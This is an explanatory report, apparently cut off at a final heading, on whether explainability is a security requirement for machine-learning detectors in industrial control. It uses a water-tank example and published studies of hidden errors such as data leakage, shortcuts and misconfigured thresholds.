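# Explainability as a security requirement for machine learning in industrial control

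## Machine learning in industrial control and the demand for explanations

Factories, power plants and waterworks use machine learning to raise alarms, inspect products and adjust processes. Machine learning software derives its rules from recorded data instead of taking them from a programmer. It is explainable if people can inspect what a model has learned and which inputs drove a given output. The usual argument for explainability is that operators don't trust advice they can't understand, and so hesitate to act on it. A stronger claim is that explainability is a security requirement. A model can pass its acceptance tests and still contain an error in its architecture, its configuration or what it learned from its training data, and on this view an unnoticed error weakens the plant's protection. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of what these models do in a plant, most of which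 can be illustrated with a single water tank.

### A tank and its control loop

A hypothetical water tank has a base of one square metre and walls one metre high. Customers draw water from the bottom at about one litre a second. An inlet valve, when open, lets in two litres a second. A level sensor measures the height of the water, and an inflow sensor measures the flow through the inlet pipe. Both send their readings to a controller, a small industrial computer programmed to open the valve when the level falls below 500 millimetres and close it when the level rises above 800. The inflow reading confirms that the valve has opened or closed.

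One litre spread over one square metre makes a layer one millimetre deep, so the level rises by a millimetre a second with the valve open and falls at the same rate with it closed. Each controller action changes the next measurement the controller receives. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and they call the valve an actuator because it acts on the process.

A real plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. The sensors, controllers, actuators and networks that run a physical process make up an industrial control system (ICS). Operational technology (OT) is a wider term for all computing that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. For decades, many plants kept their OT on separate networks. Industry 4.0, from the German *Industrie 4.0*, refers to production in which that separation ends. The Standardization Council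 Industrie 4.0, a German body that prepares recommendations for standards, has a vision of interoperability in which machines communicate with one another across companies and industries.

In *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity Aspects of I&C Systems*, a paper on instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, Ben Zid, Lou and Waedt point out that once-isolated systems are now connected to networks that cross national borders, which gives attackers more places to start. They also cite a survey by the German engineering association VDMA, which found that a third of the cyberattacks in 2017 led to failures in production or operations. Müller-Quade (2019) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* that industry still runs many old systems that can no longer take updates, so their vulnerabilities are permanent.

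### Where plants use learned models

Machine learning has four common uses in industrial control. In anomaly detection, a model of normal operation raises an alarm when readings depart from it. In predictive maintenance, a model estimates when a part will need attention, such as when the tank's valve will start to stick. In visual inspection, a model checks camera images of new products against the required quality. In process control, a model helps set the actuators. At the tank, it might forecast the morning's demand and open the valve in advance.

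The German research project EXPLAIN ran from 2022 to 2025. According to its final report, *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the power company LEAG exported about a terabyte of raw data from its plant at Boxberg, including every measured value and control setting and the archive of messages and alarms. The project partners built a dashboard that detects anomalies in the plant's operation and explains them to the operators. Another part of the project dealt with maintenance planning in rolling mills.

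Plants are most wary of using AI for process control. The operators the project interviewed wanted AI to point out anomalies and leave interventions to people. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, Beckers (2025) gives similar advice for protecting people who work at machines. Beckers writes that it is currently difficult to prove rigorously that a system with AI is safe, because the necessary rules and standards are missing and the tests are very complex. Beckers recommends using AI for assistance functions that the formal risk reduction does not depend on.

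### An anomaly detector, step by step

Suppose the waterworks adds an anomaly detector to the tank. Every ten seconds the detector receives the level, the inflow and the position of the valve. It keeps the last minute of these readings, called the window, and uses them to predict the next level and inflow. The rest of the procedure is the same whether the prediction comes from a short equation or from a neural network, which chains together many simple calculations and can have millions of adjustable numbers.

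A window of readings helps because the tank has no outlet sensor. A single reading of 600 millimetres does not show how much water customers are drawing. Six readings that rise by 10 millimetres each, while 20 litres enter the tank between consecutive readings, imply that 10 litres leave it in each interval.

Now the level stands at 600 millimetres and the valve is open. The detector predicts 610 millimetres and an inflow of 2.00 litres a second. The sensors then report 600 millimetres and 2.05 litres a second. The prediction errors, the differences between predicted and observed readings, are 10 millimetres and 0.05 litres a second. Adding a length to a flow makes no sense, so the detector first divides each error by its usual size in normal operation, say 2 millimetres for the level and 0.05 litres a second for the inflow. It squares the results, which keeps positive and negative errors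 from cancelling and gives large errors extra weight, and adds them up:

S = (10 / 2)² + (0.05 / 0.05)² = 25 + 1 = 26

For a plant with any number of sensors, where sensor i has the reading xᵢ, the prediction x̂ᵢ and the usual error sᵢ, the rule is

S = Σᵢ ((xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) / sᵢ)², with an alarm whenever S exceeds a threshold.

If the threshold is 14, the detector raises an alarm.

An operator can see from the sum that the level accounts for 25 of the 26 points, but not what caused it. A frozen level sensor would produce exactly these readings, and the controller, still receiving 600, would keep the valve open until the water reached the rim less than seven minutes later. But a customer who began to draw another litre per second would also hold the level at 600, and in that case nothing is wrong. Müller-Quade observes more generally that AI can separate the normal from the abnormal but cannot separate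 good from evil in the sense of IT security, a distinction that for now requires human analysts or rules they have supplied.

To build and test the detector, engineers divide the recorded data into training, validation and test sets. The training data come from normal operation, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions are close to the readings that followed. The validation data come from a different period of normal operation, and engineers use them to choose the window length, the network size and the threshold, which training does not set. Engineers use the test data only at the end, to compute the final score. These data have to contain attacks or faults, with a record of when each one began and ended. The three sets should come from separate periods, because readings taken ten seconds apart are nearly identical and a random split would fill the test set with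 near copies of the training data.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more of the small manipulations pass. With a reading every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, a threshold that one normal reading in a thousand exceeds will cause eight or nine false alarms daily. Changes in production also cause false alarms. Ben Zid and colleagues warn that in a flexible Industry 4.0 plant, where the process can change fundamentally within a short time, a detector that has learned one fixed process would very often report normal operation as anomalous.

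Such an acceptance test measures the model's performance only in the situations that the test data contain. For the tank, an engineer could check other situations with physics, since the next level is the present level plus inflow minus outflow, and could check whether the model has learned that relation. Inspecting a large neural network does not reveal this, because its millions of numbers are not labelled with their meaning. This black-box problem varies between methods. According to Müller-Quade, people can often interpret the results of classical learning methods very well, while for deep neural networks this remains a matter of research.

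Few operators publish plant data, and recorded attacks on real plants are rare, so researchers mostly use three public sources. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its public data cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers staged attacks. Water Distribution (WADI), at the same university, is a scaled-down network of tanks and pipes that delivers water to simulated consumers. Its data cover more than 120 sensors and actuators over fourteen normal days and two days with attacks. The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer simulation of a chemical plant, which engineers at the Eastman company published in 1993 as a test problem for process control. It has 41 measured and 12 adjustable variables, and users switch on programmed faults, such as a sticking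 valve, to test whether a method detects them.

### Safety, security and the two roles of a model

The level sensor's reading may be frozen because of an innocent fault, such as a broken wire, or because an intruder on the network is repeatedly sending the controller the value 600. The tank overflows either way. Safety is protection from harm caused by malfunction, and security is protection from deliberate interference. Engineers use different methods for each because an intruder, unlike a broken wire, can time the failure to do the most harm.

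German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so authors have to narrow it with compounds, as Mockenhaupt (2024) does in the title *Angriffssicherheit und Manipulationssicherheit bei KI-Systemen* (security against attack and tampering in AI systems). In practice, safety and security affect each other. In *Industry 4.0 (cf. smart manufacturing)*, a study for Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, Kasper (2019) checked whether published scenarios for networked production considered functional safety, industrial security and the interactions between them. The German occupational-safety commission KAN had earlier described the most serious of these interactions in *Aspects of safety and security in the emergence of Industrie 4.0*. KAN acknowledged that hackers mostly want money, but warned that an attack on a networked plant can accidentally harm people or the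 environment, and that terrorists might cause such harm deliberately.

Learned models have two roles in security, and this report covers both. Some do security work, such as detecting intruders, while others do production work, such as inspecting welds or setting a valve, and need protection themselves. *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025), published by the digital industry association Bitkom, treats the roles separately, with one chapter on the security of AI and another on AI for IT security. Explanations serve a different purpose in each role. Someone who receives an alarm from a security model needs to know what triggered it to decide whether to shut the inlet valve or call the customer. For a production model, an explanation is needed before anyone relies on it, to check whether it learned the intended task. The tank's detector has both roles, since it guards the tank and is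 also a model that an attacker could corrupt or evade.

### Where the demand came from

*Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) in Sicherheitsaspekten der Industrie 4.0* ("Artificial intelligence in security aspects of Industry 4.0") is an early German document on AI and industrial security from the Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of government, companies and researchers. Later authors date it to 2018 or 2019. Ben Zid and colleagues cite it for the points that attackers could stop a self-adjusting production line from turning out any product by manipulating its learning process, and that AI could help make up for the shortage of skilled staff and improve protection. Müller-Quade refers readers to it for more detail on networked production. The trade fair Hannover Messe describes what is very probably the same document, though without giving a title. It describes 28 pages for experts and decision-makers,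 mostly about generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other learns to tell them from real data. These three accounts mention attacks, staffing and methods of defence, but no demand for explanations or warning about hidden errors. They therefore suggest that the document preceded the demand for explanations but was not its source.

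The demand does appear explicitly in an April 2019 white paper that Müller-Quade wrote with seven co-authors for the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a separate expert network that the German research ministry set up in 2017. Where AI helps security staff respond to attacks, they call the traceability of its decisions an important factor in the cooperation. Where AI itself needs protection, they list explainability as one of four lines of research, alongside resistance to manipulated inputs, better testing and learning methods that preserve privacy. They write that black-box approaches are problematic in security and that developers must try to explain the decisions of learning systems as well as possible, because in some applications the person who works with the system has to be able to follow and judge the factors behind a decision.

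The white paper warns that a learning system can drift unintentionally from its intended task, and that people, as the last line of control, may trust it blindly because the situation is too complex for them. It stops short of claiming that explanations will reveal errors. Six years later, the same network, Plattform Lernende Systeme, went further in *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025). That publication names quality control in production as a field in which people must be able to question a model's results, and adds that explanations give developers information to improve their systems. Government agencies also addressed AI in operational technology in guidance published in 2025. The security argument for explainability needs more than these texts supply. It has to show that an error can survive testing, that such an error helps an attacker or hinders a defender, and that a person who reads an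 explanation will find the error.

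## Hidden errors in architecture, configuration and training

A hidden error is a departure from a model's intended function that its acceptance tests do not detect. The engineers specify that function; for the tank's detector, it is to raise an alarm when the readings do not fit the tank's normal operation. In most projects, acceptance testing consists of scoring the model on held-back records from the same plant and period as the training data.

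A hidden error is systematic, meaning that the model goes wrong whenever a certain condition arises, and the test data happen not to contain that condition. A crash is not a hidden error, because a detector that stops sending output gets attention at once. Neither is a known limitation, such as a note in the manual that the detector does not cover the first hour after maintenance. Random mispredictions are also excluded. If noise pushes one normal reading in a thousand over the threshold, the test score already includes those false alarms and the operators can plan for them. A hidden error also has little to do with a prediction error, which is often a sign that the detector works.

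Under this definition, a better test can turn a hidden error into a visible one. An error that a simple test would have found is a weak argument for requiring explanations, so it helps to ask which test, if any, would have exposed each error.

Published security research often tests machine learning poorly. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped settle disputes, and they gave papers the benefit of the doubt. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of them the data did not properly represent the problem, at least in part, and in 73% the training process used information that would not be available in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances found.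 Of the 135 authors contacted, 49 replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one mistake. The 30 papers were hand-picked, so the percentages do not apply to commercial products. But these papers had passed expert review, and a plant's acceptance test rarely gets that much scrutiny.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose engineers train two detectors on the tank's records, in which the inflow was always 2 litres a second when the valve was open and zero when it was closed. The first detector learns that the level rises by 10 millimetres in ten seconds if the valve is open and falls by 10 if it is closed. The second learns that the level changes by 10q − 10 millimetres in ten seconds, where q is the inflow in litres a second. Both rules fit every record, and a test with more records of the same sort will give both detectors the same score. Then the pressure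 in the supply pipe drops, and the open valve lets in only 1.5 litres a second. The level now rises by 5 millimetres in ten seconds, as the second rule predicts, while the first rule still predicts a rise of 10.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models whose average loss, on new data of the same kind as the training data, is close to the lowest achievable. Training returns one of these models, and which one depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the random numbers with which training starts). Comparing the models' average losses doesn't show which of them have learned the right relation.

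Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early records determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population are infectious at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Fitting the model to the early weeks therefore produces one of these forecasts more or less by chance.

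The same thing happens with large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, and changed only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test set, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated images. In a second experiment, ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks attached similar probabilities to their diagnoses for all four familiar camera types, but quite different ones for the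 new type.

None of this evidence comes from a control system, but it plausibly applies to one. Plants replace sensors with other manufacturers' products, much as clinics buy new cameras. A waterworks that retrains its detector every year draws a new model from F each time, so operators can infer less about this year's detector from their experience with last year's than they would expect from the matching test scores.

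D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific required behaviour instead of measuring the average score. One type scores the model separately on subgroups of the data. Another shifts the data in a known way, such as a new camera or a lower supply pressure. A third changes a single input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Stress tests would have exposed several of the errors described in the rest of this section, but someone has to think of the required behaviour first.

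### Errors of architecture

A model's architecture determines which relations it can represent, so no amount of training data can correct an architectural error. A clear example is a detector that checks each signal separately and raises an alarm if any one has an unusual value.

In the tank's normal operation, the level rises from 500 to 800 millimetres in 300 seconds and falls back in another 300. The valve is open while the level rises and closed while it falls, so each valve position and each direction of the level takes up half the time. A detector with separate checks models how often each of these states occurs, but not which ones occur together. If it treats the signals as independent, it assigns any combination a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

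| Combination | Share of normal operation | Estimate from separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open, level rising | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Valve open, level falling | 0 | 0.25 |
| Valve closed, level rising | 0 | 0.25 |
| Valve closed, level falling | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The combination "valve closed, level rising" never occurs in normal operation. It means that water is entering through a valve that is reported closed, either because the valve leaks or because an intruder has opened it and is falsifying its position. The detector rates this combination as no more anomalous than the other three, so any threshold that catches it also raises an alarm throughout normal operation.

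Ordinary testing finds this error only if the test data contain an attack that breaks the relation while keeping each value normal. Recorded attacks are often cruder. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) examines three attacks on a gas pipeline's pressure sensor, all of which the dataset describes as random values. Two of them send readings such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly sends readings within the normal range, such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues left one attack at a time out of the training data, the three models they tested still caught the absurd readings but missed many of the plausible ones. These models did not necessarily check signals separately, but the example shows how a test consisting mainly of absurd readings would make a detector that does check them separately look better than it is.

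An engineer could build a suitable test without any recorded attack by taking an hour of normal data and reversing the valve position throughout. Each value would still be ordinary on its own, but a detector that raised no alarm would fail the test.

An architecture also includes the steps that prepare the data, and these can discard information the task requires. Arp and colleagues give an example from outside industrial control. VulDeePecker is a neural network designed to detect security flaws in program code, including places where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The preparation cuts each code snippet to 50 elements and replaces specific numbers with placeholders. In some snippets this removes the size of the block or of the data, which makes it impossible to tell whether the data fit. The network still reached an AUC (area under the curve) of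 0.984. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen flawed snippet higher than a randomly chosen sound one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

Arp and colleagues then trained a far simpler linear model that only registers which short runs of neighbouring elements occur in the snippet. It had about one eighteenth as many parameters as the network and an AUC of 0.986. At the same false-alarm rate, it found 96.3% of the flawed snippets, while the network found 81.8%. They conclude that the network was probably combining telltale elements instead of following the logic of the program. Comparing the network with a simple model takes an afternoon, and here it exposed a likely flaw that the AUC alone did not reveal.

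### Errors of configuration

Configuration covers the settings that training leaves to the engineers. The most familiar is the alarm threshold, which engineers often set at a percentile of the scores from normal operation. A detector that produces one score a second produces 86,400 a day. If the threshold is the 99.95th percentile, about 43 normal scores a day exceed it. If someone types 99.5 instead, about 432 do, ten times as many. The number of separate alarms will be smaller in both cases, because consecutive scores often exceed the threshold together.

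A threshold set too low is soon noticed. Counting the alarms on one normal day will expose it, and if nobody counts, the operators will complain. A threshold set too high is harder to notice. At the 99.995th percentile, normal operation exceeds the threshold only about four times a day, so the control room is quiet, but small manipulations go undetected. Only a test that includes small manipulations would reveal the problem, because large ones raise the alarm at either setting.

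A threshold can also look correct in testing but perform worse in service. Arp and colleagues describe systems whose developers chose the threshold from the results on the test data. Such a threshold is fitted to those particular records, and it may be hard to reach the same balance between missed attacks and false alarms with different traffic in service. Repeating the test cannot expose this, because the same records produce the same inflated score. Arp and colleagues consider a separate validation set sufficient to prevent this mistake.

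Scaling errors can be harder to notice. The tank's detector takes 2 millimetres as the usual error for the level and 0.05 litres a second for the inflow. Suppose an engineer enters the inflow's usual error as 3, because the data sheet gives it in litres a minute. If the supply then fails while the valve is open, the inflow is 2 litres a second below the prediction. This should add (2 / 0.05)² = 1,600 points to the score, but with the wrong setting it adds only (2 / 3)² ≈ 0.4, so the detector has practically lost its inflow sensor.

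An acceptance test that simulates a supply failure would still pass. After ten seconds, the level is 20 millimetres lower than predicted, which adds (20 / 2)² = 100 points, far above the threshold of 14. This deviation in level hides the mistake, which has no effect until somebody falsifies only the inflow reading. A test that disturbs one sensor at a time would find it immediately.

A short window can also make the detector miss a leak. The detector estimates the customers' demand from the last minute of readings. If a pipe bursts downstream and the draw rises from 1 to 1.5 litres a second, the first level reading after the burst is 5 millimetres lower than predicted. That adds (5 / 2)² = 6.25 points, which is below the threshold. As new readings fill the window, the detector treats the higher draw as customer demand, and the errors shrink. Filling the tank from 500 to 800 millimetres now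 takes ten minutes instead of five, but the detector misses this because a one-minute window never contains a complete filling. If the waterworks also bought the detector to find leaks, this is a hidden error, and the test data would have to include a moderate leak to show it.

On/off signals cause a related difficulty. Software that treats the valve position as a continuous number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) may predict 0.5 when the data leave both positions possible, although an on/off valve is never half open. Dividing the error by the signal's standard deviation makes the problem worse. For a valve that spends half its time in each position, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a valve that is open when the software predicted closed contributes only (1 / 0.5)² = 4 points. With a threshold of 14, the valve position can never trigger an alarm by itself.

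Building a real detector involves many such decisions. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes experiments on the SWaT and WADI data in which the researchers kept one reading every five seconds and scaled SWaT's on/off actuators to the range from 0 to 1. They removed SWaT's chemical analysers and the first six hours of its recording, when the plant was starting up. In WADI, they dropped four alarm signals that never changed and filled gaps by linear interpolation between the readings on either side.

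All of these choices are documented, so they count as known limitations. They would become hidden errors if a waterworks took over the detector without the list of choices and assumed that it was monitoring the water's chemistry. The straight lines drawn across gaps in the data are also a concern, because drawing one requires the reading after the gap, which a detector in live operation does not have yet. The test therefore did not measure how the detector handles gaps in service.

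### Errors of training

A model can have a suitable architecture and careful settings and still learn the wrong thing from its data. The best-documented examples concern predictive maintenance of ball bearings, where models are trained to recognise wear from vibration. The standard data come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in the United States, where researchers recorded vibration under several loads from bearings with damage to the inner ring, the outer ring or the balls.

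Many studies cut these recordings of bearing vibration into short segments and split the segments at random between training and test data. Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, so a model can learn to recognise individual bearings and remember which fault each one had. It then scores almost perfectly on other segments from the same bearings, but a factory needs it to diagnose bearings that were not in its training data. The test score does not show that the model relies on the identity of the bearing, because information from the training data has passed into the test, a problem known as leakage.

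Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite two earlier audits. In the first, 40 of 41 studies that used the CWRU data had a design open to this bias. In the second, only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 divided the data rigorously. Vieira and colleagues added 18 papers from 2025, ten of them drawn at random from suitable papers in one leading journal. Eight of the 18 divided the data at random, and one did not report its method. The other nine divided it by operating condition, such as the load, which still puts the same bearing in both the training and test data. Most of the 18 reported results above 98%, and five reported 100%. Years of published warnings have changed practice very little, at least in this field.

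In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when the training and test data came from different bearings. But keeping some bearings for the test also leaves fewer for training, which alone could make a model worse. To check whether the leak explained the high scores, Vieira and colleagues therefore trained a model once and changed only the test data.

The effect was demonstrated first on artificial data, where the right answer is known. The simulation covered 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with three measurements that indicate a fault and 48 that only identify the individual bearing. Each useful measurement averages 1.5 on a faulty bearing and 0 on a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible rule takes the mean of the three and compares it with 0.75. The noise in this mean has a standard deviation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so the threshold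 lies 1.3 standard deviations from the average of either group, and the rule is right in 90.3% of cases. Accuracy on bearings absent from the training data can exceed this limit only by luck. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs all 51 measurements, exceeded it when the test included bearings from the training data.

The leaky test would also have led an engineer to install the worse model. It ranked the logistic regression above a small decision tree, which could use only a few measurements and had less opportunity to memorise. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training data included at least four bearings.

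On real vibration data from Paderborn University, careless divisions of the data gave almost 100% accuracy. When Vieira and colleagues used different bearings for training and testing, their neural network reached an AUC between 55% and 80%, depending on how they prepared the signal. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, so the gap is only indicative. However, the original Paderborn study, which reported 98.3% accuracy, and a few others apparently kept the bearings apart and still reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this.

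*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that CWRU recorded only one configuration with no damaged bearing, so any split of those recordings puts the same healthy bearings in both the training and test sets. The test rig holds two bearings, one at each end of the motor, and when one is damaged the other is usually healthy. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained with the healthy bearing from one end and tested with the healthy bearing from the other. Once engineers know about the leak, ordinary testing can find this error, and the correct test takes no more effort than the faulty one.

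Leakage hides a model's reliance on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in general. A shortcut can also remain when training and test data are cleanly separated, if the whole dataset contains it. Arp and colleagues trained a detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and its accuracy was 99.4%. When the malicious apps came from Google's store instead, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the share of malicious apps that the detector found dropped from 96.4% to 84.6%. One of the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from.

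In a second case, Arp and colleagues examined a recording of network traffic from nine internet-connected devices and three PCs. The Mirai malware infects them 74 minutes into the recording. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from 13 small neural networks, found 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window found 99.6%. The infection changed the volume of traffic so drastically, and normal traffic stopped so completely, that almost any method would have succeeded. A high score on this recording is therefore no evidence that a detector does anything more sophisticated than measure volume, though the comparison does not prove that Kitsune relied on volume alone.

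*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), warns that learned associations of this kind can make a security model look effective when it cannot generalise. Explanations are one way to discover these associations. The examples from Arp and colleagues show that a second source of data or a comparison with a very simple rule can also reveal them.

Models trained on recorded attacks can also take a shortcut by learning those attacks instead of the plant's normal operation. Kus and colleagues tested this on the gas pipeline data, which contain 274,628 network packets. About 22% of the packets belong to attacks, which span 35 types in seven categories. The researchers trained three published models with publicly available code, leaving out one attack category at a time, and measured what share of the omitted category's packets each model detected.

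For commands that change the control system's settings, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) detected 97.8% of the packets after normal training and 2.2% when this category was left out of training. For commands that change the state of a device, a neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Two of the models still detected practically all attacks with illegitimate function codes even when that category was left out, probably because these codes never occur in the pipeline's normal traffic and another attack category in the training data used similar ones.

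Kus and colleagues also left single attack types out of the training data. For many types, this reduced detection only slightly because a similar type remained. Neighbouring types of attacks on settings, for example, manipulate the same value, so a model trained on one often detects the other. A random split of the data has the same effect on a larger scale, since it puts examples of every attack in both the training and test sets. Ordinary testing therefore misses the error, while leaving out whole categories exposes it with the same data and models.

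The study covers fewer models than Kus and colleagues wanted. They sent requests to the researchers who wrote four other papers and received one reply, a refusal. They then tried to rebuild those models themselves but could not reproduce the published results. The finding also has a narrower scope, because it applies only to models that train on attacks. A detector like the tank's, which trains only on normal operation, cannot memorise attacks. According to earlier work that Kus and colleagues cite, such detectors generally perform worse and raise more false alarms, which may explain why researchers are drawn to models that train on attacks.

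A detector trained on normal operation needs records that really are normal. Suppose the tank's valve stuck for twenty seconds at every opening during the weeks of recording. The detector will learn the delay as normal, and because the test data come from the same weeks, no test score can reveal the error. A technician could notice it by comparing the delay with the valve's data sheet. An intruder might even plant such a fault.

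The labels in public datasets raise a similar problem. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), examines how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detection. It notes that SWaT's process is so large and slow that an attack's effects can appear late and continue after the attack ends, until the plant settles. If the label ends with the attack, an alarm during the recovery counts as false. Engineers who raise the threshold to remove these supposed false alarms make the detector less sensitive. The survey found SWaT and a gas pipeline dataset in 20.4% of the publications it covered, so a quirk in either can affect many studies.

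Plants also change after the training data is recorded. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) compares the distribution of each signal's values in the training and test data. It plots the share of readings below any given value for each period and measures the area between the two curves. The difference was large for many SWaT signals. In BATADAL, a year of hourly data from a water network, all signals but one had similar distributions in both periods. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports that the baselines of SWaT's chemical analysers shift by 18 standard deviations between records, and excludes the analysers for that reason.

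Turrin, Erba and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* that many detection methods assume stable distributions. They add that some methods detect fewer than 70% of the anomalies in certain ICS datasets, for unclear reasons. Their framework checks whether a dataset's sensor readings are stable in normal operation before anyone relies on that assumption.

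Ordinary testing can expose this kind of error if the test data come from a later period than the training data, because the detector then produces many false alarms. The study of lightweight networks advises researchers who have both datasets to use both when selecting signals, which in practice means dropping the signals that have drifted. Arp and colleagues count any use of test data to choose signals as a mistake, because nobody has the later readings at the time of training. They are surely right about acceptance tests. Dropping the signals that drifted during the test removes the evidence of drift, so the detector is scored as if the plant were more stable than it is. Only monitoring in service will catch changes that occur after the recording ends.

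### A pump that follows the clock

The definition is harder to apply to a model that predicts whether a pump is running and raises an alarm when the pump's actual state differs from the prediction. The operators start the pump when their shift begins at six in the morning, and the model has learned to predict the pump's state from the time of day. It is right nearly every time until the plant moves the start of the shift to seven, after which it raises an alarm every morning. It is unclear whether the model contained a hidden error before the change.

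Whether the model was already wrong before the shift plan changed depends on what the engineers specified. If its function was to predict the pump's behaviour under the existing shift plan, it worked correctly, and someone should have documented its dependence on the plan as a limitation. If its function was to predict the pump's behaviour from the water level and the demand, so that an alarm would sound when the pump ran without need, the error was there from the first day and the new shift plan only made it visible. No alarm would have sounded if the pump had started at six with the tank already full, and that was an error even if it never happened. If nobody specified a function, there is no way to decide whether the model was wrong.

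Arp and colleagues reach a similar view from their own cases. A correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, so they recommend defining the objective in advance and checking what the model has learned against it. This also prevents engineers from justifying a shortcut by declaring after the fact that it was intended. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove wrong.

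For the pump, held-back records from the same shift plan would never expose the error. A simple stress test would expose it by moving the clock forward an hour, leaving every other input unchanged, and checking whether the prediction changes. But only an engineer who already suspected the clock would run this test. SWaT has 51 signals to vary singly and 1,275 pairs, and engineers must also decide how much to vary them and in which state of the plant. They need a way to choose among these tests, and a method that pointed to the clock before anyone suspected it would be useful for that alone.

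## Why a hidden error is a security concern

A model that expects the pump to start at six, whatever the water level, is a nuisance when the shift plan changes. It is a security problem if someone who knows about the clock can run the pump against a full tank at six without setting off an alarm. The argument that leads from hidden errors to security has four premises:

1. Plants rely on learned models to protect or control their processes.
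2. These models can contain errors that acceptance tests miss.
3. Such an error can hide an attack, or let someone cause harm by steering the plant into the condition in which the model fails.
4. Defenders cannot repair an error they do not know about, or guard against it.

It follows that finding hidden errors is part of a plant's security.

This argument supports a duty to search for hidden errors, and a stress test is one way to search. It supports requiring explanations only if we also assume that people who read them find hidden errors, including some that testing would have missed. Kus and colleagues exposed errors without explaining any outputs, by leaving attack categories out of the training data. Fraunhofer IPA, the German institute for production research, therefore goes too far when it claims in *mastering artificial intelligence* that improvements are possible only when people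 understand the reasons for a decision.

Security agencies are cautious about relying on explanation tools. In 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology (OT). They recommend that operators explore explanation tools where possible, but call it an open question whether the techniques would be adequate for OT. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), one of the partners, describes explanation methods as useful for improving models in industry, but doubts that assessors can use them securely and reliably. On this view, an engineer looking for errors in the plant's own model has better grounds for using explanations than an inspector who has to judge a vendor's product.

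### Error, vulnerability, threat and attack

An error is a departure from the model's intended function. It becomes a vulnerability if someone could exploit it to cause harm. A threat is a possible source of that harm, such as a person with a motive and the means, and an attack is that person's attempt to cause it.

The wrong unit in the tank detector's settings is an error that leaves the detector practically without its inflow sensor. It is also a vulnerability if outsiders can reach the inflow signal over the network and a false value could do damage. A dismissed contractor who still has a working password is a threat, and the attack begins when the contractor sends the first false reading. The engineer can remove the error by correcting one number. Cancelling the password stops the contractor, but the next person who gets in can still exploit the error.

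Many errors never become vulnerabilities. If an inspection model misjudges parts in a colour the factory does not make, that error would be very hard to exploit. Plants also have vulnerabilities unrelated to learned models, such as outdated controllers.

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), who work at BSI, list adversarial attacks and poisoning attacks as examples of vulnerabilities specific to AI. An adversarial attack alters a model's inputs to mislead it, and a poisoning attack manipulates its training data. Both threaten integrity, the protection of information from improper change. The other two goals of IT security are confidentiality and keeping systems available to authorised people when they need them.

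In a poisoning attack, the attacker creates an error rather than exploiting an existing one. Müller-Quade warns that the integrity of large training sets is hard to verify, and describes backdoors, with which an attacker programs wrong decisions in advance for special situations. An acceptance test will miss this deliberate, hidden error unless the test happens to include the situation that triggers it, which the attacker already knows.

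### Two waterworks with the same blind spot

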